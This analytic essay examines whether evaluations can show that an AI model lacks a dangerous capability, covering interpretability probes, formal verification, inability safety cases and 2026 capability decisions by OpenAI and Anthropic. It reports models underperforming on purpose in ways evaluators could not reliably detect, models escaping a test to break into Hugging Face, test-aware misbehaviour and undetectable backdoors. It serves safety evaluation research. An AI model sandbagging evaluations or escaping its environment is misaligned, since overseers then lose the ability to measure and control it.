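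The match also depends on which interventions are allowed. In one of their examples, 99 voters belong to three groups, and the simplified model records only each group's total vote. The match holds if the only interventions are advertisements aimed at the voters, but it fails if someone can change one person's vote, because the simplified model has no corresponding change. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models. For a claim that no prompt can elicit a capability, the match has to cover only the internal states that prompts can produce. Someone with stolen weights can also edit those states directly, so a claim that they cannot elicit the capability needs a stronger match.

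### An interchange intervention on a small network

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. They propose that the network adds x and y first, then adds z. To test this, they take an internal value from the network's run on one input, the source, and insert it into a run on another input, the base. They call this an interchange intervention.

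Suppose the network has two internal units, u and v, and outputs u + v. In one version, u holds x + y and v holds z. In another, u holds x and v holds y + z. Both give the correct sum for all 1,000 possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

| Run | u holds x + y | u holds x |
|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 2, 3 | u = 3, v = 3, output 6 | u = 1, v = 5, output 6 |
| Source input 4, 5, 6 | u = 9, v = 6, output 15 | u = 4, v = 11, output 15 |
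| Base input with u from the source | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The algorithm gives 12 if we set its first sum to 4 + 5 and keep the 3 from the base input. The first version also gives 12, but the second does not, so u can't be the algorithm's first sum in the second version. The intervention reveals a difference that the outputs alone could not.

One agreement doesn't prove that the algorithm describes the network. Geiger and colleagues require agreement for every base and every source, which means checking a million pairs for the first sum and doing a corresponding check for z. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) later carried out a complete check on a network with 34 units. They had set its weights by hand to detect when the shapes match in both of two pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base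 with one source and 531,441 with two.

### What sampled interventions leave open

For larger networks, researchers usually test a sample of interventions and report the share on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, called the interchange intervention accuracy. In the 2021 paper, a network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on a difficult test of logical inference, and its internal states partly matched the algorithm that had generated the correct answers. A simpler network scored 46%, and its internal states did not match the algorithm. This is good evidence about how the first network works, but because the match was only partial, the network may not follow the algorithm on some inputs.

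Suppose a third adding network works like the first version, except that it outputs 99 when u is 18 and v is 0. Only the input 9, 9, 0 triggers this. A random interchange intervention takes u from the source and v from the base. The chance that the source begins with two nines is 1 in 100, and the chance that the base ends in zero is 1 in 10. The intervention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the exception, the same as a random behavioural test. If researchers run 300 random interventions, they have a 74% chance of missing it.

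An average is therefore the wrong measure for certifying that a capability is absent, for the same reason that a model's average error at each step was. Geiger and colleagues note that some definitions of approximate abstraction use the largest disagreement instead. An evaluator would need to limit this largest disagreement, but can't establish it from a sample of interventions.

Knowing the network's structure helps much more if researchers use it to check every case. The diagram of the third network shows that the output depends only on u and v. Researchers can compute u for all 100 pairs of x and y and v for all ten values of z, then check the output for each of the 190 combinations of u and v. These 300 checks cover all 1,000 inputs and are certain to find the exception. For inputs from 0 to 999, three million checks would replace a billion. A tester who sees only outputs can't use this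 shortcut, because they don't know that the output depends only on u and v.

### When any algorithm fits

Trained networks seldom keep each of an algorithm's variables in its own unit, so researchers look for a map from a layer's activations to new coordinates and assign the variables to those. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a match between network and algorithm becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because under the paper's assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

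Two of the assumptions explain why. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from a layer's state, run the algorithm itself, and choose a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Researchers then attribute the map's computation to the network. The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it already solves the task.

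Their experiments went further than the theorem. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task in which a sentence introduces two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. With a complicated map, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights, which could not do the task.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we define A as the rock's first or third state and B as its second or fourth, the rock has run the program. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. If he was right, saying that something implements a program would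 tell us nothing about it.

David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that an object implements a program only if it would also follow the program's rules from states it never entered and in response to inputs it never received. But he found this condition too weak, because an object with the right outputs and an internal record of its inputs could still count as implementing far too many programs. He therefore also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object.

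Interchange interventions test some of Chalmers's unrealised cases, because they put the network into combinations of states that no ordinary input produces. But a layer whose state identifies the input is the internal record that caused trouble for his account, and a map that mixes all the units in a layer does not meet his requirement of separate parts. In both debates, therefore, the correspondence needs a limit on its complexity.

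The proof that absence carries over from a simplified model still holds despite the triviality result, because it applies to any map, however strange, that meets the three conditions. But someone has to establish those conditions for every input. Sutter and colleagues assume in their theorem that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs, so a match of this kind can't be the evidence that they do. If researchers instead fit the map to a sample, a high score may show only that the map was powerful enough to fit that sample.

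### Restrictions on the map

The strictest option allows no translation, so each variable corresponds to its own group of units. A common compromise is a linear map, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the ability to do the task began to appear around training step 3,000, and the match under a linear map followed a similar course. Under the most complicated map, the match was nearly perfect throughout training. Only the linear match therefore gave information about the network. But even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the map may have learned part of the task.

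Researchers can also measure how complicated a map has to be, or test it on unfamiliar material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the complicated map on some names and tested it on others, it failed, although it had worked on new sentences with familiar names. Whether the match looked genuine therefore depended largely on the choice of test inputs.

These restrictions make a successful match stronger evidence that a capability is present, because fewer matches can succeed by accident, but they make a failed search weaker evidence that it is absent. If researchers allow only linear maps and find no trace of a method for writing exploits, the network may still use that method in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings in networks.

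### Why a probe that finds nothing proves little

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's activations, such as whether a piece of code contains a flaw. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each either 0 or 1, and are equal when the code is safe and different when it is flawed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. No choice of weights and cut-off classifies all four combinations of a and b correctly. If the four are equally common, standard training produces a linear probe that does no better than chance, although a probe that checks whether a equals b would be right every time.

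Mahran makes the general point that a probe can show that a distinction is absent only if the probe loses none of the information in the representation it reads. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the network's representations of them must differ. But if the readings are the same, the representations may be identical, or the probe may have merged two different ones.

A more powerful probe merges fewer distinct internal states, but it may compute the answer itself from information that the network never uses for that purpose. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. When evaluators are trying to show that a capability is absent, this error only raises a false alarm. But to train a more powerful probe, they also need examples of the information they are looking for, and they may not know how the network represents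 a capability they have never seen.

Even a lossless reading of a network's internals would rarely prove that it lacks a capability. It would do so only if a layer that all information must pass through gave the same representation to two inputs that need different answers. But Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are first set at random. If this remains true after training, evaluators will find differences between the representations of almost any two prompts, but those differences don't show whether the network can do anything useful with them.

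Any practical inspection is also limited in what it can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour that no efficient examination of the weights will detect.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that a network has a property for every input in a region. One technique passes whole ranges of values through the network, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of 0 and x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.5 and y is between 0.6 and 0.7. Since x − y is always between −0.3 and −0.1, one calculation shows that the unit outputs 0 for all of these infinitely many inputs.

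The ranges can also cause false alarms. If x is between 0 and 1, treating the two terms in x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. In a deep network, such errors can grow until the ranges exclude almost nothing. A verifier can avoid these errors by considering each combination of units being on or off, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations, more than 10^90. Good programs rule out most combinations without examining them, although the general problem is NP-complete.

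In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 internal units and only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Later programs have verified some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for small changes to one image at a time.

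Robustness to small changes is easy to define. An engineer takes an image, allows each pixel to change by up to 1%, and requires the label to stay the same. The permitted inputs and forbidden outputs can both be defined numerically. "Cannot write a working exploit" has no comparable definition, because whether a text works as an exploit depends on the program it attacks and the computer that runs it. An evaluator can try one text on one target, but a verifier needs a condition that covers every text the model might produce.

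Before a verifier can prove that a model cannot produce an exploit, someone has to decide exactly what it should prove, and a larger verifier would not remove that step. A list of known exploits would be too narrow, since a model could write a new one. A ban on all computer code would cover every exploit written as code, but no useful programming model could pass. The ban would still miss English instructions that let a person write the exploit, and harmless-looking fragments that become an exploit when someone joins them. The model also chooses its words partly at random over thousands of steps, so the proof would have to limit the probability of an exploit over the whole process.

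### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) combines formal proof with explanations of how a network works. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers using this method write a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on the network's performance. A good explanation lets the verifier skip work without making the bound much weaker. The 300 checks on the adding network are a proof of this kind, since they replace 1,000 separate tests.

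A poor explanation makes the bound looser but not false. Suppose the researchers skip every combination in which v is 0. The verifier must then count all 100 inputs that end in zero as possible errors, so it guarantees an accuracy of only 90%. The true accuracy is 99.9%, so the guarantee is still correct. The method also discourages the trivial explanation that troubled Hubinger. If researchers claim that every part of the network matters in every case, the verifier can't skip anything and the proof is as long as exhaustive testing. Because researchers can obtain the explanation however they like, the method comes close to the standard Hubinger wanted, though only for properties that someone can define exactly.

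These proofs normally give a lower limit on how well a network does a task. To support a claim that a capability is absent, researchers would have to count harmless outputs as correct. A guarantee of 99.9% over a distribution of prompts would then limit the rate of harmful outputs to 0.1%. Unlike a 95% confidence bound, this limit can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. But it is still an average, and an attacker could look for prompts in the remaining 0.1%. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, the guarantee would have to exceed 99.9% to rule out even one harmful output.

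So far, the method has worked on very small networks. Gross and colleagues used transformers with one attention layer and without some standard components of a language model. They trained them to pick the largest of several numbers. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later applied the method to small networks that learn the multiplication tables of algebraic groups. Unlike writing an exploit, both tasks have an exact right answer for every input.

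The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation leaves a small unexplained remainder at each step. With 100 remainders of up to 0.01 each, a worst-case proof must allow for a total error of 1, in case they all point in the same direction. If their directions were random, the total would typically be about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees for typical cases. This might make larger networks manageable, but an attacker who can choose the input may find one on which the remainders add up.

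### Internal evidence in published assessments

In the auditing games, the blue team misclassified most of the models even though it could inspect their internal activity. That result gives no reason to accept a clean inspection in place of fine-tuning.

Developers have also begun to publish evidence from inside their models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that it had suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and that some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. The experiment concerned alignment, but evaluators could use the same technique when testing for a dangerous capability. If suppressing the patterns raised the model's score, they would have found ability that the ordinary test missed. If the score didn't rise, the model might lack the capability, or the evaluators might have suppressed the wrong patterns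 or damaged the capability in the process.

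## From tested tasks to untested capabilities in safety decisions

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test scores, some fine-tuning results and perhaps a little evidence from inside the network. But the developer is worried about harms involving tasks that nobody can safely test, such as attacking a working power station. Developers therefore use the evidence they have to argue that the model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. This is called an inability argument.

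Goemans and colleagues write out this argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety case template for frontier AI* counts a system as unable to do something if it can't do it even with every safeguard removed. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the system (control), or that the system could do the harmful thing but wouldn't (trustworthiness). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers in 2024 already relied on it, often without saying so.

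### The cyber argument, premise by premise

Reduced to essentials, the template has four premises:

1. To cause the harm, an attacker needs the system to have a certain capability.
2. A set of proxy tasks represents that capability, so a system that had it would do well on them.
3. The system did badly on the proxy tasks.
4. The evaluators brought out the system's best performance.

The first premise comes from a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the system makes this person as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. A developer can't examine every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues would test the "easiest" ones, which require the least skill. They expect a system that can't help with those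 to be harmless in the other combinations too. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for these they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. They admit that harm could happen before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. A program can score the result automatically. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To decide which score counts as dangerous, evaluators give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only an internet search, and look for the score that separates the two groups.

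The fourth premise requires the evaluators' effort to match the attacker's. If the attacker is a government, evaluators have to improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more work brings little gain. Even then, the government may have a private collection of software flaws to train on that the evaluators lack. Goemans and colleagues would compensate for this gap by lowering the score that counts as dangerous.

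Each step also includes a claim that nothing is missing, and two of these claims have no supporting evidence. One is that the adequacy of the proxies depends only on the choice of tasks and the danger score. The other is that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a capable system might fail. Goemans and colleagues label both as assumptions and suggest giving each claim a probability. If an evaluator gives each of the four premises an independent 90% chance of being true, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. If any premise were false, the argument would fail, although the system might still be harmless.

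### Which way the proxy has to point

The argument depends mostly on the proxy premise. Barnett and Thiergart state that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a system could fail the proxy and still succeed at the dangerous task.

Evaluators like realistic, demanding proxy tasks because success on them is alarming. These tasks are good for showing that a capability is present, but a system that fails one may still be able to cause harm by an easier method. To show that a capability is absent, evaluators should use a task that any dangerous system would have to be able to do. Such a task is usually easier than the dangerous one.

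Goemans and colleagues want proxies that are strong indicators of the real capability, which is a weaker requirement than that every capable system pass the proxy. Suppose researchers have 40 systems, half of which can do the dangerous task. Eighteen of the capable systems pass the proxy, as do two of the others. The proxy is then right about 90% of the systems, but two of the 20 that fail it can do the dangerous task. That may be good enough for some decisions, but people usually mean something stronger when they say a system "cannot" do a task.

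Using people to set the danger score also assumes that a model and a person with the same score have similar untested skills. A person who solves 30 security exercises usually has many related skills that the exercises don't test, but a language model with the same score may have a quite different set. So an evaluator needs some reason to think that a system that fails the proxies would also fail the untested task. The three common reasons are that the system lacks a skill the task requires, that the task is harder than those it failed, or that its scores reflect a few general abilities that are too weak for the task.

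### When a necessary skill is missing

A system can't do a task that requires a skill it lacks. Attacking software that is available only in compiled form, without its readable source code, would seem to require reverse engineering, the skill of working out what compiled code does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this skill with 262 problems. Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. If a system solved none of them, an evaluator might conclude that it couldn't attack such software.

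The conclusion fails if the system can do the task another way. It might find a flaw by feeding the program random inputs until it crashes, or someone might give it the source code. A new tool, such as a decompiler that turns compiled code back into something readable, could also do part of the work that the system cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system may learn a missing skill from material in its prompt. A system that narrowly fails at every component of a task could therefore still reach the required level.

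In one of OpenAI's own tests, evaluators gave Astra a description of a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the fix. The task was meant to test whether Astra could use this information to write a working exploit, and it did not. But it then recalled a different flaw from its training and used that to take control of the program, which is what an attacker would want.

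In ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges, OpenAI gives credit only if a judge confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. This rule is sensible for measuring a particular skill, and it catches cheating. But an exploit that uses a different flaw does the same damage to the target's owner, so an evaluator who wants to show that a system can't break in should count every successful exploit.

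An argument that a system can't reach a goal because it lacks a skill has to cover every route to that goal. Even if evaluators show that the system fails on all three routes they know of, the argument still depends on there being no fourth. It is strongest when the task requires the skill by definition, and weakest when the skill is only how people usually do the task.

### When the untested task is harder

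This argument assumes that tasks have a fixed order of difficulty, as mazes do for Burden's maze solver, so that a system that fails at the tenth task can't do the fifteenth. Goemans and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they test only the easiest risk models.

The pattern does not hold when a system's skills are uneven. OpenAI tested Astra on two sets of biology questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. The first set used well-known published procedures with glaring errors, and the second used unpublished procedures with subtler ones. Experts at the 80th percentile scored 54% on the first set and 36.4% on the second, so the second seemed harder. Astra scored 41% on the first and 48% on the second, or 45% and 63% if its refusals count as correct answers. Different experts took the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who assumed that Astra would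 also do worse on the second set would have been wrong.

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI placed its cheaper model Terra in the highest cybersecurity category, although Terra left 49.7% of the tasks in a command-line coding test unsolved and OpenAI recommended other models for the hardest coding. Failing about half of those tasks did not show that Terra couldn't write serious exploits.

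METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, orders software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, and METR called measurements above 16 hours with those tasks unreliable. If a system solves two of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on tasks that long runs from about 5% to 85%, so the result doesn't show whether its horizon is above or below 16 hours. If it solves all five, its horizon could be 30 hours or 300. Repeating the five tasks would make the scores on them more precise but add no information about longer tasks.

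A reading of "at least 16 hours" is therefore only a lower limit. It doesn't show that the system can't do a month-long project, because the reading is limited by the length of the tasks in the test suite. Even a suite with hundreds of month-long tasks would give an upper limit only if longer tasks were harder for the system in the way they are for people, and if the evaluators had brought out its best performance.

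### When a few abilities predict most scores

Systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few hidden abilities may explain most of their scores. Suppose writing exploits depends on coding and general reasoning, with coding counting twice as much. A system with estimated levels of 30 in coding and 45 in reasoning has a predicted exploit-writing score of (2 × 30 + 45) / 3 = 35. If the danger threshold is 40, the evaluator concludes that the system is below it.

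How safe that conclusion is depends on how much of the variation in scores the two abilities leave unexplained. Suppose the scores of earlier systems on this task have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two abilities explain 90% of the variance, which would be an excellent fit. The prediction errors then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If they follow a normal distribution, there is a 5.7% chance that the true score is above the threshold of 40. With 20 such tasks and independent errors, there is a 69% chance that the system exceeds at least one threshold.

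Researchers must also estimate the weights, meaning how much a task depends on each ability, from other systems' scores on that task. They cannot do this if nobody has tested the task or if every earlier system scored zero. A new tool or training method can also change the weights.

OpenAI's results for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show how misleading it can be to summarise an AI system's capabilities as one general ability. In tests by Irregular, a security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. In an OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. But on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, the two systems scored 0.528 and 0.529. On one set of biology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, Astra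 scored 61.6% and Sol 67.6%. Anyone who estimated Astra's general ability from these biology tests would have missed the jump in cybersecurity. A behavioural model with separate biology and security abilities could fit these results, but the fit wouldn't count as a prediction if the model was chosen after the results were known.

### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every way it could cause harm, that the proxies are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. Regulators would stop development if the tests revealed serious danger or if the developer couldn't justify the assumptions.

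Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as being able to test a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it. If evaluators fail with that much access, an outsider with less access and no greater skill should fail too. But anyone who steals the weights gets the same access, so they point out that this argument also depends on the developer's security. For a system acting on its own, they see no current way to justify the assumptions, since it might take routes no human would think of.

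Developers also try to predict what their next model will be unable to do. They look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This approach further assumes that the precursors are necessary, that evaluators will have time to notice them before the dangerous skills appear, and that someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms. But a dangerous skill may appear before the next evaluation, or at the same time as its precursor if a single improvement produces both.

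Goemans and colleagues are more optimistic about what a developer can do with imperfect evidence. They don't claim that their template guarantees safety, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar inability argument, doesn't claim that the sketch would be sound. Goemans and colleagues say that developers make the argument anyway, so it is better to write it down where others can find its weak points. They would also leave a safety margin by treating a fairly low score as dangerous.

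A margin helps only against routes that someone has tested, and only if they know roughly how far elicitation might fall short. Project Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, and few developers would leave a margin that wide.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the evidence a developer needs should depend on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. It adds that people can be justified in acting without having ruled out every other explanation. A company that publishes a model's weights needs a much stronger argument that the model lacks a capability than one that offers the model over the internet, because only the second can withdraw the model if the argument turns out to be wrong. The same reasoning supports Barnett and Thiergart's strict rule where the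 harm would be catastrophic, since withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the harm.

### How findings of inability aged

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from a simulated 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's completion rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but the three completions show that it can carry out the whole attack.

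An average of 16 steps doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was only halfway to being dangerous. A system that always gets stuck after step 16 would have that average and never finish. A system that has a 95.3% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure would also average 16 steps, but it would finish about 22% of the time. Raising its chance per step by one percentage point would increase its completion rate to 30%. To predict what the next model will do, an evaluator needs to know where the runs ended and why.

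Proxies also become less useful as models improve. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag test, the kind of proxy used in the 2024 template, because its models did too well for the scores to be informative. A developer can't use a test that a system passes to argue that the system lacks the skill. Goemans and colleagues had also described AI systems' ability to mount cyberattacks on their own as speculative. Less than two years later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

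The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic said models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models. The earlier finding may well have been right about the older models, but it did not justify a claim about the newer ones.

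Some of the evidence on precursors is favourable. OpenAI began treating a model as "High" in cybersecurity, its second-highest level, in February 2026, and placed Astra in the highest level, "Critical", in September, so the lesser capability appeared about seven months earlier. But OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical only after it had built the model and its staff were using it.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

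Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. To show that a model is below Critical, an evaluator has to rule out both capabilities.

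On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI claimed neither that Astra had the capability nor that it lacked it, so it needed no premise about proxies or elicitation. In effect, the company put the burden of proof on showing that the capability was absent. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

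By 1 September the company believed that Astra did meet it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites Astra's perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised without helping. According to the system card, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

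These successes prove that Astra could attack those targets. They don't quite prove that the Critical designation was correct, because its first condition refers to "many" systems and every level of severity. OpenAI had to generalise from the targets it tested, which was reasonable for a decision to add safeguards because a mistake would lead to too much caution.

Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's tests, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer with only those results could have argued that Astra was below Critical. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The targets also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Either way, Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests still stand despite its failures in Irregular's.

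OpenAI did make an inability argument for biology. It rates a model Critical in biology if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI supposes that the main obstacles include having creative ideas and designing new pathogens, and it uses four prediction tasks as proxies for design.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
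|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How readily certain bat coronaviruses enter animal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short on all four tasks, so OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. The argument works only if every dangerous route requires the kind of design skill these tasks measure, and none of the four tests creative ideas. OpenAI says that the tasks are less directly relevant to threats than the real problem, and that three of the four thresholds, for which it consulted 14 outside experts, were difficult to set.

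The elicitation premise is also in doubt. OpenAI used a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which removes one cause of failure. But the same card describes all its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. If 0.528 is a lower bound, it doesn't show that Astra's ability is below 0.600. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, and concluded that OpenAI probably couldn't detect this reliably. This weakens the evidence that Astra didn't hold back in the biology tests, though it doesn't suggest that Astra did.

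The four results do make the Critical capability less likely, and OpenAI kept the safeguards for the High level in place. But the company applied different standards to cybersecurity and biology. In August it treated Astra as potentially Critical in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, whereas in biology it decided against doing so based on low scores on four proxies.

### Anthropic's decisions on CB-2

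Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had not reached CB-2.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reaches the same judgement "with some uncertainty", and the premises behind such a finding are easiest to see there. Anthropic argues that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, and that Mythos 5.1 can't functionally replace that talent. This argument from a missing skill fails if the model speeds up everything else so much that a team can manage with fewer or less skilled experts. In June, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and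 that its CB-2 judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. A model can therefore be very useful to people trying to make a novel weapon and still be below CB-2.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that an earlier version of the CB-2 threshold concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the later one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that greatly helps such a team without replacing its specialists could meet the first description and not the second. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore a weaker assurance than it would be under the earlier wording.

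The evidence comes largely from people's judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, notes that the finding depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. For automated AI research, a separate risk, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. Staff who work with a model every day may notice limits that a test misses. But the survey records what 16 people believe the model can't do, and they have only seen it do tasks that somebody gave it.

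For other models, Anthropic argues by comparison. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 was below Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is the argument from an order of difficulty, applied to a ranking of models instead of tasks. It holds only if Mythos 5 is below the threshold and Sonnet 5 is also weaker on untested tasks. Sonnet 5's weaker results on every automated evaluation are good evidence for the second condition.

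The argument for Claude Opus 5 is less secure. Anthropic described the model's AI research abilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5 and judged that it was also below the threshold. If a model is only just below a threshold, a comparable one could be just above it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison, provided that the lower price and higher speed don't change the answer, but objects that Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer distinguish between models. A series of findings can then depend on one direct assessment of the most capable model, and any mistake in that assessment affects them all.

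Anthropic has also used the more cautious wording. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave enough dangerous help to call for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

### After the Critical designation

OpenAI has since placed more models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, including Terra in October. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in November, after researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but Help Net Security's account of the October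 decision still used the definition of Critical from the framework's April 2025 version.

OpenAI can no longer argue that these models are safe on the grounds that they can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) instead describes training models without live internet access, monitoring what they do, and requiring stronger evidence that they behave as intended. These measures support safety arguments based on control and trustworthiness.

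Control also depends on a claim that the model lacks a capability, because the safeguards work only if the model can't get around them. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from their restricted environment. If the models fail, the company still has to justify the same premises about untested routes and whether the models tried their best.
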